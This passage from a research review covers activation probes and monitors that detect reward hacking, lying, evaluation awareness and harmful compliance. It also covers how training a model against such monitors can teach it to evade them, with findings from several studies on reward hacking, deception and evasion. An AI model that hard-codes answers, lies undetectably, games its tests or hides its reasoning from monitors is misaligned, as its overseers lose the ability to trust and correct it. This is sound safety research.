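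In all three model families, the monitor's average score tended to rise with the share of reward hacking in the training data. On the mixed models, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was between 0.76 and 0.95, using GPT-4o's judgments of the answers as the reference. The signal appeared early in the Llama model's written reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it was strongest near the end. A monitor that reads a fixed point in the reasoning could therefore work on one model and miss the same behaviour in another.

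One weakness is that the training labels record which version of the model wrote the text, so the monitor may partly have learned to recognise each fine-tuning run. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this by labelling what a single model did. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, using prompts that allowed shortcuts. A GPT-5.4 judge reviewed most of the attempts for altered tests, hard-coded answers and similar tricks, and a rule marked the rest as honest.

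An attempt counted as cheating even if the trick failed, because a model that deletes one test but still fails another has behaved the same way as one that cheats successfully. The main measure compares honest and cheating attempts at the same problem, so a probe can't do well by learning which problems the model tends to cheat on.

The monitor scores each token as the model writes it, using activations from layers 18 and 24, and averages the eight highest scores. Combined with other activation probes and 22 simple features of the finished code and tests, it had an average AUROC of 0.997 on held-out problems. This figure doesn't show how much the activations contributed. Where the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of cheating attempts changed them, and many of those changes are visible without looking inside the model.

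The prompts also elicited the cheating by permitting shortcuts. Without that permission, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. The detectors still worked on held-out attempts without the permissive wording, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00. Jiang and colleagues also used the monitor as a penalty in reinforcement learning, which poses a different problem because it rewards the model for evading the monitor.

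### Knowing that it is a test

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only when tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness, and researchers have probed for it in the same model at each stage of its public training. The lie and cheating studies lack such stage-by-stage measurements.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described real use or an evaluation. They tested it on real users' messages and on questions from a benchmark about honesty. In each of six models, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, which is modest. The users' messages and the benchmark questions also differ in topic and style.

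They repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model available in 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, using the base model and the models produced by supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the training for its reasoning version, Think. The distinction was already present in the base models. Supervised fine-tuning strengthened it and rotated its direction by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 in the larger. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reasoning training were within about 4 degrees of one another.

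A probe fitted on the base model would therefore need checking after supervised fine-tuning, while one fitted after fine-tuning could probably keep the same direction through the later stages. But Heidari and colleagues didn't test a frozen probe, and scores can shift even when the direction stays the same. They also studied general post-training, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of safety data.

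The models' written responses changed differently. The table shows the share of responses in which a GPT-5.4 judge found any sign that the model thought it was being tested.

| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports that the larger model's remarks about being tested became more common between the DPO and Think checkpoints, while the corresponding internal direction hardly changed. The remarks roughly doubled again after about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. For individual prompts, the probe's score was a weak predictor of whether the model would mention a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 at every layer. A developer who counts these remarks could therefore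 reach the opposite conclusion about the same training run from one who reads the activations.

### When the model no longer thinks it is lying

Most deception probes depend on a conflict between what the model represents as true or right and what it says or does. Training can remove this conflict without hiding anything. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. If the model still represents the sky as blue, it is lying. But it might have come to believe the claim, or have learned the sentence as a reflex, without representing it as false.

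Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, found that deception probes can miss harmful behaviour when training has pushed a model towards treating that behaviour as right.

A changed belief is a different failure from a hidden signal. When Jayabahu's models deceived rivals, their activations still represented the truth, and a better-fitted probe recovered it. If a model has come to believe a false claim, no choice of layer, token or probe will reveal a lie, because the model isn't lying, though the harm to the user may be just as great. Safety training could plausibly cause either failure. If raters consistently prefer a false claim, the model may learn to make it while still representing it as false, or may come to believe it.

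When a probe misses a false denial, it is hard to tell from the score whether the probe failed or the model believed what it said. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with free users. The model denied the goal to both groups. The probe caught 94% of the denials to business customers at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users doesn't believe it has the goal. That may be right, but the same explanation could be given for any miss, so it needs evidence from outside the probe.

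For the model that underperformed at mathematics, adding an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation raised the probe's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93. The probe could evidently detect that model's lies, which makes it more likely that the model hadn't recognised its denials as false before the example was added.

Cooney and colleagues tested beliefs through tasks that depend on them indirectly, such as asking the models with a gender secret to translate sentences into French, where the grammar depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. Their two base models applied the planted belief in 60% and 78% of such tasks. An earlier model by other researchers, trained to believe that the user was female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time. Probe results on a model like that are hard to interpret, since many of its supposed lies may not be lies. Cooney and colleagues also point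 out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the test cases are always lies that some method can already detect.

Censorship offers an example of trained deception that researchers did not create for an experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions and collected both truthful and false answers from each. In all but the smallest model, every type of probe distinguished truthful from false answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98. This suggests that the developers' training had often changed what the models said without changing what they represented internally as true. The evidence is not conclusive, because false answers on these topics may share a recognisable official style that the probes could be detecting. An outside model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the answers from their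 text alone.

A monitor can avoid the question of what the model believes by looking for the conduct itself. Jiang and colleagues' labels depend on what the model did to the code and tests, so a model that deleted a test would count as cheating even if it saw nothing wrong with doing so. But someone has to specify the bad conduct in advance, whereas a lie detector was appealing because it might catch misconduct nobody had thought to list.

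## Training a model against its own monitor

The loss in ordinary safety training depends on the model's replies, so any drop in the accuracy of an internal monitor, such as a probe, is a side effect. If a developer adds the probe's score to the training objective, training can improve that score in two ways, which the objective rewards equally. The model can stop doing what the probe detects, or it can keep doing it while producing activations that the probe scores as safe.

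Developers might still want to train a model against its own monitor, because a probe can detect things that people miss when they read the replies. A convincing lie earns a good rating from a labeller who doesn't know the facts, and training on that rating teaches the model to lie. A lie detector that reads activations might flag the same answer. But researchers have shown that training can teach models to escape internal monitors, so developers need to know when training on a monitor improves behaviour and when it only teaches the model to evade the monitor.

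### The objection and the case for studying it

In March 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called training a model on the results of interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique." *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes his argument that developers should train only on a model's output, not on what these tools reveal about how the model produced it. Developers rely on the tools to detect misbehavior, and training on their results teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

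Byrnes accepts this for language models but makes one exception for systems that store beliefs and desires separately, as Byrnes thinks the human brain does. In such a system, a reward based on the monitor could change the desires without directly changing the beliefs that the monitor reads. Language models don't store the two separately, so the same update can change both.

In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, Nanda (2026) argues for doing this research, though he considers losing an independent test the strongest concern. All training optimises some stand-in for the behaviour people want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on replies but forbid training on activations. Activations might even let developers train for goals that replies can't express, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model knowing it is being watched.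 Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as the final test, since no existing lie detector seemed trustworthy.

Nanda's argument rests partly on the claim that gradient descent tends to find the easiest way to lower the loss. If the model can easily learn to behave well, the probe only has to be harder to fool than good behaviour is to learn. If the model can do well on the task only by fooling the probe, the probe has to withstand everything that training can do to it. The same probe could therefore be a useful training signal for one task and useless for another.

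Nanda also guessed that training against a frozen probe might ruin that probe, but that a researcher could probably fit another one afterwards. Refitting the probe every hundred steps or so worried Nanda more, because it might produce a model whose representations no probe could easily read. Unfortunately, Nanda added, refitting would probably also make the training work better.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of this research, proposes a less absolute rule. Developers may train on any measure of good behaviour, provided they have other measures that are kept out of training and don't fail along with it. Holding back a second probe may not be enough, since two probes of the same model can share blind spots.

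### Loss, reward or label

A probe can enter training as a loss, a reward or a label, and these put different amounts of pressure on the activations. Suppose the probe gives the activation $h_\theta$ a score $z = w \cdot h_\theta + b$. If the score is part of the loss, the gradient includes

$$\nabla_\theta z = w^\top \frac{\partial h_\theta}{\partial \theta}$$

Each update then pushes the activations directly against the probe's direction $w$, even for text that stays exactly the same.

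In reinforcement learning, the probe's score can instead form part of a reward $R(y)$ for each reply $y$ that the model writes. The standard update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here the reward is only a number. Training makes replies that the probe scores as safe more likely, but no term rewards the model for writing the same reply with different activations. The review credits this argument to Taufeeque and colleagues and warns that the protection is partial, because the model can still learn to write misleading replies that the probe misses.

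Activations can also drift without pressure from a probe, as they did when Taufeeque and colleagues' general deception probes failed after reinforcement learning on a coding task. Adding a probe penalty did not increase the drift. According to the review, a new probe fitted on that task still detected hard-coded answers with an AUROC of 1.00. The trained models had become more likely to call hard-coding acceptable, so the general probes may have failed because the models no longer treated it as deceptive.

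Using the probe to label training data is the most indirect of these uses. The probe helps decide which of two replies is labeled better, and training then uses only that label.

### Frozen probes and updated probes

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used the most direct form, a loss. Probes were their only source of information about good behaviour. For harmfulness, they started from two models that answer most harmful requests, an abliterated Llama-3-8B and an early Mistral-7B chat model with no moderation. For honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. Their method works as follows:

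1. Fit one or more probes on labelled completions, so that a positive score means harmful or dishonest. The harmfulness probes used 750 completions of each class.
2. Let the current model write replies to 16 prompts, half of them from each class.
3. Score every token of those replies and update the model to lower the loss.
4. Either leave the probes frozen, or continue fitting them to the updated model's activations on the original labelled completions.

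With $K$ probes and the reply tokens $\mathcal{T}$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(0,\; 1 + z_k(h_t)\big) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}} \,\Vert\, p_\theta\big)$$

The first term is a hinge loss, which reaches zero when every probe scores every token −1 or lower. The KL term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary instructions close to those of the original model. Libon and colleagues tried single probes and groups of probes, on both raw activations and a non-linear transformation of them.

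The hinge loss applies equally to replies to harmful and harmless prompts, so it does not keep the two classes apart. Moving every activation the same distance against $w$ would satisfy a single frozen linear probe. The frozen runs came close to this, with scores for both classes falling together until the harmful ones crossed the boundary and the probe loss went to zero. The models' average score on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how much a reply would help someone do harm, stayed above 0.40.

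The frozen probe failed more thoroughly as a training signal than as a monitor. Harmful and harmless activations remained separable throughout these short runs, and the damage to the monitor resembled a uniform drop in scores, which an operator can largely fix by setting a new threshold.

Updating the probe prevents this solution because the boundary moves with the activations. The training can still succeed by making the model's replies more like the harmless completions, as its designers want, or by making harmful and harmless text indistinguishable inside the model, as Nanda feared. With updated probes, harmful compliance fell substantially in both models, and average performance on three general benchmarks stayed close to its original level.

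Training also improved honesty on the MASK benchmark, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it states when asked plainly. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a group of non-linear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear ones. Each score has a standard error of about 0.05 because the test used 100 prompts, and Libon and colleagues picked the best training step using the same prompts. The larger gains are probably real, but the ranking of the probe setups is uncertain.

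### What the models wrote instead

A low StrongREJECT score means that a reply is useless for causing harm, which is a lower standard than being a good refusal. At the training steps that Libon and colleagues selected, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies to harmful requests. Some replies steered the request towards something innocent. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the retrained Llama said that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

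Other replies were pseudo-compliance, which looks like the harmful answer but leaves out or fakes the useful part. One was a script for secretly mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computer that used nonexistent functions. A large share were disrupted text, such as a list of bare numbers or one sentence repeated many times. Mistral produced the most disrupted text. Libon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe objective doesn't specify what a good response should look like.

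So the fall in harmfulness overstates how well the models had learned to handle harmful requests. Pseudo-compliance is also misleading. If the model mistook an innocent technical question for a dangerous one, the user could receive a confident answer that doesn't work. The honesty runs did not have this problem. Their replies stayed coherent, and the trained model challenged false premises that the original model had accepted.

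The models trained with updated probes rarely refused. One advantage was that abliteration had little effect on them, because they barely used the refusal mechanism it removes. Libon and colleagues found that abliteration changed these models' StrongREJECT scores by only −0.03 to +0.07. The same edit raised the score of Meta's standard Llama-3-8B chat model from 0.09 to 0.76.

### What refitted probes recovered

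Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to the models trained with updated probes to check whether the signal had survived. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer. The first column of results uses held-out text similar to the probes' training data, and the remaining columns use three other sets of 100 examples per class.

| Model and property | Trained against | Like the probes' training data | Fine-tuning prompts | Benchmark prompts | Independent data |
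|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | Nothing | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Mistral, harmfulness | One linear probe | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Mistral, harmfulness | Non-linear group | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama, harmfulness | Nothing | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Llama, harmfulness | One linear probe | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama, harmfulness | Non-linear group | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
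| Qwen3, honesty | Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3, honesty | One linear probe | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3, honesty | Non-linear group | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

Libon and colleagues' main evidence that oversight still works after training is the first column of results, where AUROC is 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for honesty. That column alone would be weak evidence, because its test text resembles the text used to train the probes, but the other columns mostly support the same conclusion. These results count against Nanda's worry about regular refitting, at least for training of this length.

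The important exception is honesty on MASK, the benchmark Libon and colleagues used to measure the improvement in behaviour. A refitted probe scored only 0.69 to 0.72 there, too low to reliably confirm that the model had become more honest. Training didn't cause this, since the probe score on the original model was only 0.73.

The harm monitor was also weaker than its AUROC suggests. If scores for harmful and harmless text are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 corresponds to catching about 20% to 30% of harmful text at a 1% false positive rate. The original Mistral's 0.88 corresponds to about 25%. Training preserved most of the signal, but even before training, the signal on this data was too weak for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare.

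It also matters who wrote the text the probe reads. The first column uses existing labelled answers, and the original model wrote the answers to the fine-tuning prompts. But an operator needs to catch the harmful replies that the retrained model still produces, which have already survived training against a probe. Testing refitted probes on those replies would be a harder and more relevant audit.

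These results are also little evidence about how well a developer's original monitor would work after training. The updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees in 50 steps, so an old probe could easily become inaccurate. Libon and colleagues' conclusion about monitorability applies to a developer who has labelled data and uses it to refit the probe.

The optimisation pressure was modest too. The harmfulness runs lasted 50 updates (800 replies) and the honesty runs 30 (480 replies). *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained Mistral through a probe for 400 updates. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, which changing the threshold can't fix. Probes refitted at different layers still reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.87.

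Moving the original monitor to another layer would not have helped much. The loss acted at layer 19, but its gradient also passed through the earlier layers, and the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. Longer training therefore broke the original monitor across most of the network but left a signal that a new one could read.

In one alternative, a frozen copy of the original model reads each reply and the probe scores the copy's activations, so the reward doesn't use the trained model's activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* found that this kept the original probe's AUROC intact on Mistral, even though the harm direction in the trained model rotated by about 50 degrees. So rotation alone can't be why the other training ruined the probe. However, models trained with the frozen copy refused 14% to 20% of harmless XSTest prompts,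 compared with 2% to 10% for models trained directly through a probe.

### Lie detectors that label preference data

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested the indirect approach, in which a probe influences only the preference labels. Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a collection of about 65,000 examples. Each example gives the model some facts and a question, with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

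Cundy and Gleave fitted a lie detector on 5% of the data and used it to decide who labels each answer. Flagged answers go to an expensive labeller who prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheap one who believes convincing lies. They simulated the labellers by assigning a reward of 1 to the truth, 2 to an undetected lie and −1 to a detected one. Under the preference formula that RLHF reward models use, a labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth with probability $\sigma(2-1)$, or 73%, and a detected one with probability $\sigma(-1-1)$, or 12%. If the detector catches a share $t$ of the lies, the labellers prefer the lie in $0.73(1-t) + 0.12t$ of pairs. That share drops below half once $t$ exceeds 0.38.

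A model that learned only this average preference would become honest with any detector that caught more than about 38% of lies. Under reinforcement learning, however, the trained model lied in response to most questions when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, and its deception rate passed 85%. Yet at 70%, the labels favoured the lie in only 30% of pairs. The reward model had evidently learned something about which lies the detector would miss, and the language model had learned to produce them.

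Three conditions decided between honesty and evasion:

- **The detector's recall.** Detectors that caught more than 90% of lies mostly led to honest models, because few successful lies remained in the data to learn from.
- **The training algorithm.** The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces those with the highest rewards, so the model can discover what passes. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, and its deception rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.
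- **The KL penalty.** With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in around 90% of replies, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less.

Detectors could still partly separate lies from honest answers in the models that learned to evade them. After training with a detector that caught 57% of lies, one model lied in 93% of its replies, and almost all of those lies scored below the detector's threshold. Many still scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

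In these experiments, the detector always scored replies using the original model's activations. A lie passed because of how the trained model worded it, regardless of the trained model's own activations. The evasion is evidence that training can exploit a monitor's mistakes, but not that training erased or moved an internal signal.

### Larger models and unprompted lies

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning on Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters. They held the KL divergence from the starting model near 0.15 at every size. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of replies that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. A cheaper version, which rejected every flagged answer instead of paying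 an expert to check it, worked about as well.

Better detection explains only part of this trend. Larger models were already more honest before training, with deception rates ranging from around 80% in the smallest to below 20% in the largest. In a statistical analysis, the starting model's honesty had about as much influence as the reward model's preference for undetected lies. The result for the largest model comes from a single run, and each test used 200 prompts.

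In the follow-up, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues also refitted the detector on the activations of the trained 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. The rate of undetected deception did not change beyond the normal variation between runs, which suggests that training had not hidden lies that the original detector would have caught. Stale harm probes, by contrast, recover most of their accuracy when refitted.

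The detector's training data mattered more. When it matched the task, a detector that caught 90% of lies wrongly flagged only 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used detectors trained on other collections of lies, false alarms rose to between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. An expert would then have to check a large share of honest answers, so the detector would save little effort.

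Most of the lies in the held-out test came from models that the researchers had instructed to deceive. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive answers from the 8-billion-parameter model were unprompted, and only 122 of the 2,928 from the 70-billion-parameter model. For each kind of lie, the researchers measured how often the detector scored a deceptive answer higher than the truthful answer to the same question. The rate was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed lies and 0.53 to 0.72 for unprompted ones, where 0.5 is chance. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of the larger model's.

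Some of these misses may be labelling errors, because the unprompted lies mislead through omission or euphemism, and several reveal the damaging fact almost as clearly as the truthful answer does. But training on human ratings could plausibly encourage deception by omission and euphemism. The high recall that favours honesty in these experiments may therefore be hard to achieve for the lies that developers most need to find.

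### Training without a probe can do more damage

A probe's signal may not survive training even when the model has no incentive to fool the probe. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used DPO to train the 1-billion-parameter base version of Gemma-3 to reply to abusive comments without being abusive. They sampled five replies to each comment, then used either a text classifier or linear probes to choose the best and worst. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

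| Who chose the preferred reply | Toxic replies after training | Probes kept out of training: AUROC | Refitted probes: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training on the text classifier's choices damaged the signal most, even though it involved no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by probe score encourages the model to preserve the features that the probe uses. That is possible, but the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies in every condition. Another explanation is that the text classifier also labeled the test replies as toxic or not, so training on its choices may have removed the most obvious toxic replies and left borderline ones that would be hard for any probe to classify.

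The experiment is too small to decide between these explanations. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four replies. They also tried adding a probe's score to the loss while training on toxic comments. The probe used in training ended with an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 without it in the loss, and refitted probes reached 0.973. Toxicity fell only slightly, from 38% to 35%.

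Training can also aim to make deception easier to detect. In a small project with Llama-3.1-8B, one researcher fitted a deception probe on role-play scenarios and then fine-tuned the model to help the probe classify them correctly, with a KL penalty to keep its text coherent. The probe got better at detecting deception in new examples from the same collection but worse at detecting other kinds. Training fewer parameters reduced this decline but did not eliminate it. The model had learned to mark deception in a way that was specific to those scenarios.

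## Using safety training and internal monitors together

A developer who uses both safety training and an internal monitor wants the monitor to catch what training failed to prevent. That works only if the two safeguards fail on different requests. They may fail on the same ones, because the monitor reads the same activations that produce the model's reply, and every round of training changes those activations.

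### Probes as the first layer

OpenAI monitors its own staff's use of its models in layers, starting with activation probes, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) calls Layer 0. The next layers are a model that reviews flagged activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. According to *Rogue AI Agents*, the probes read every token the model generates and escalate worrying signals.

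This order costs less. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent research, says that running a separate classifier as capable as the monitored model can double the cost of inference. A probe adds almost no cost. The review highlights work in which combining probes with a classifier greatly reduced the cost and lowered the error rate.

If later layers examine only what the probes escalate, they can't catch harmful requests the probes miss, so a first-layer probe can use a lower threshold than one that blocks requests by itself. A harm probe with an AUROC of 0.946, the median for Duan's harmfulness probes before any update, would catch about 48% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate, 73% at 5% and 84% at 10%, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread for harmful and harmless requests. At the 10% rate, the second layer would have to review ten times as many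 harmless requests as at 1%.

A stale probe in the first layer is also easy to overlook, because a drop in escalations after safety training could mean either that the model is behaving better or that the probes have stopped working. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. Audits can help distinguish the two explanations if they include traffic that the probes did not flag.

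OpenAI also aims to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide or evade. Keeping probe scores out of the loss and the reward removes the most direct incentive, but others remain. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training as one of the company's methods. If a developer kept whichever version of a model triggered its monitors least, it would select for evasion as well as for good behaviour. This selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training on the score. Choosing one of ten versions uses at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, bits of information from the monitor, while a probe in the loss influences every update.

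OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining monitoring with alignment training, sandboxes that contain models and safeguards that block dangerous actions. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The primer warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

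### When models write down less of their reasoning

Many monitors of AI agents are language models that read an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to this text outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

Models may already be getting harder to monitor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening in its tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was trying a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. Marcus (2026), in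 *Red Alert*, objected that the technique could make this kind of monitoring difficult or impossible. Experts consulted for *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report, disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in their activations will become dominant.

Safety training can also make the reasoning text less informative. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, discusses process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps as well as good answers. Process supervision might make models safer, but it may require training on the chain of thought, which could teach the model to write reasoning that looks good. The brief says process supervision might still be the right choice.

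Activations exist whether or not the model writes anything down, so internal monitors become more valuable as the text shrinks. A probe, however, detects only the property that its builder chose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a tool at Anthropic that doesn't need the question in advance. It consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns one activation $h$ into a written explanation $z$. The second, the reconstructor $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. The pair trains to minimise

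$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

This loss doesn't require the explanation to make sense to a person, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the passages that produced the activations. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the reconstruction. The final models accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the tool's explanations of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, the test overstates how much safety training has achieved, and monitoring in real use matters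 more.

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations. With only 50 conversations in this comparison group, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, so evaluations only slightly above 5% are weak evidence.

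Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the activations towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered the other way. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations they tried. On the blackmail test, however, the explanations showed awareness less often than the model's own text did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often the model suspects a test.

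The explanations also contain invented details. They are more reliable about the theme of a text than about names or quotations, and more reliable when the same claim recurs over several tokens. In one case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 as the answer to a sum, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The explanations mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive, and a second method confirmed that it had computed 491 before using the tool.

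The compute required is another obstacle to using the tool as a live monitor. A model as large as the one under study can have to write several hundred tokens to explain a single activation, while a probe needs one multiplication per coordinate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents the tool as a way to understand Claude and improve its safety, and auditors can use it to suggest which properties deserve a probe. The tool can presumably also become less accurate when the model under study is updated, because its own two models learned from one version's activations. An auditor could check for this without labels by measuring the reconstruction error on the updated model.

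### When both safeguards fail on the same requests

Suppose harmless fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals so much that it answers 40% of harmful requests, as happened with several models in Cao and colleagues' experiments. A frozen probe checks each request using its old threshold. In their models with weakened refusal, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the template's last token, but at most 3% at the request's last token.

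The dangerous requests are those that the model answers and the probe misses. If $a$ is the share answered, $m$ the share missed and $\rho$ the correlation between the two, their share is

$$a\,m + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,m(1-m)}$$

This can't exceed the smaller of $a$ and $m$.

| Token the probe reads | Harmful requests missed | Answered and missed, if independent | Answered and missed, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
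| Template's last token | 39% | 15.6% | 39% |
| Request's last token | At most 3% | At most 1.2% | 3% |

In the worst case at the template's last token, the probe flags every request the model refuses and only one in 40 of those it answers. Its recall would still be 61%, but nearly all the requests it caught would be ones the model refuses anyway.

The true figure at that token must be well above 15.6%, because the misses are concentrated among the requests that the model answers. In models that answered at least ten harmful requests, the frozen probe's score at the template's last token separated answered requests from refused ones with a median AUROC of 0.70 to 0.96, depending on the original model. The same probe's scores before fine-tuning separated them with an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.68, so most of these requests were not borderline cases before fine-tuning shifted their scores.

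One request asked Llama-3.1-8B for tools to scrape email addresses. On a scale from the original harmless average (0) to the original harmful average (1), fine-tuning on general instructions moved the request's position from 0.65 to 0.01 at the template's last token, and the model complied. At the request's last token, the position rose from 0.84 to 0.90. A large drop at the template's last token did not always lead to compliance. A request for help culturing resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30 there, and the model still declined it. At a correlation of 0.5, the share of requests that the model answers and the monitor misses would be 27.5%.

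A monitor adds protection only when the safety-trained model fails to refuse a harmful request, so the most useful measure of a monitor is its recall on the harmful requests that the model answers. Developers can measure this by running the model and the monitor on the same test prompts. They can't calculate it from the model's refusal rate and the monitor's overall recall alone.

The low miss rate at the request's last token applies only to prompts like those used to fit the probe. Cao and colleagues also tested harmful requests from other benchmarks, and the probe at that token missed 49% to 73% of them even before fine-tuning. If a model answered 40% of harmful requests and its failures were independent of the probe's, 20% to 29% of harmful requests would be both answered and missed. At worst, the share would be 40%. On unfamiliar prompts, the probe at this token could therefore give less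 protection than the table shows for the other position, even though its accuracy holds up better after fine-tuning.

### Choosing where to read

A developer who expects to keep fine-tuning a model should put at least one probe on the request itself, because the harm signal there kept its strength in all of Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models. The probe can use the last token or the average of the activations over the whole request. With the average, their frozen probe kept between 90% and 102% of its original separation.

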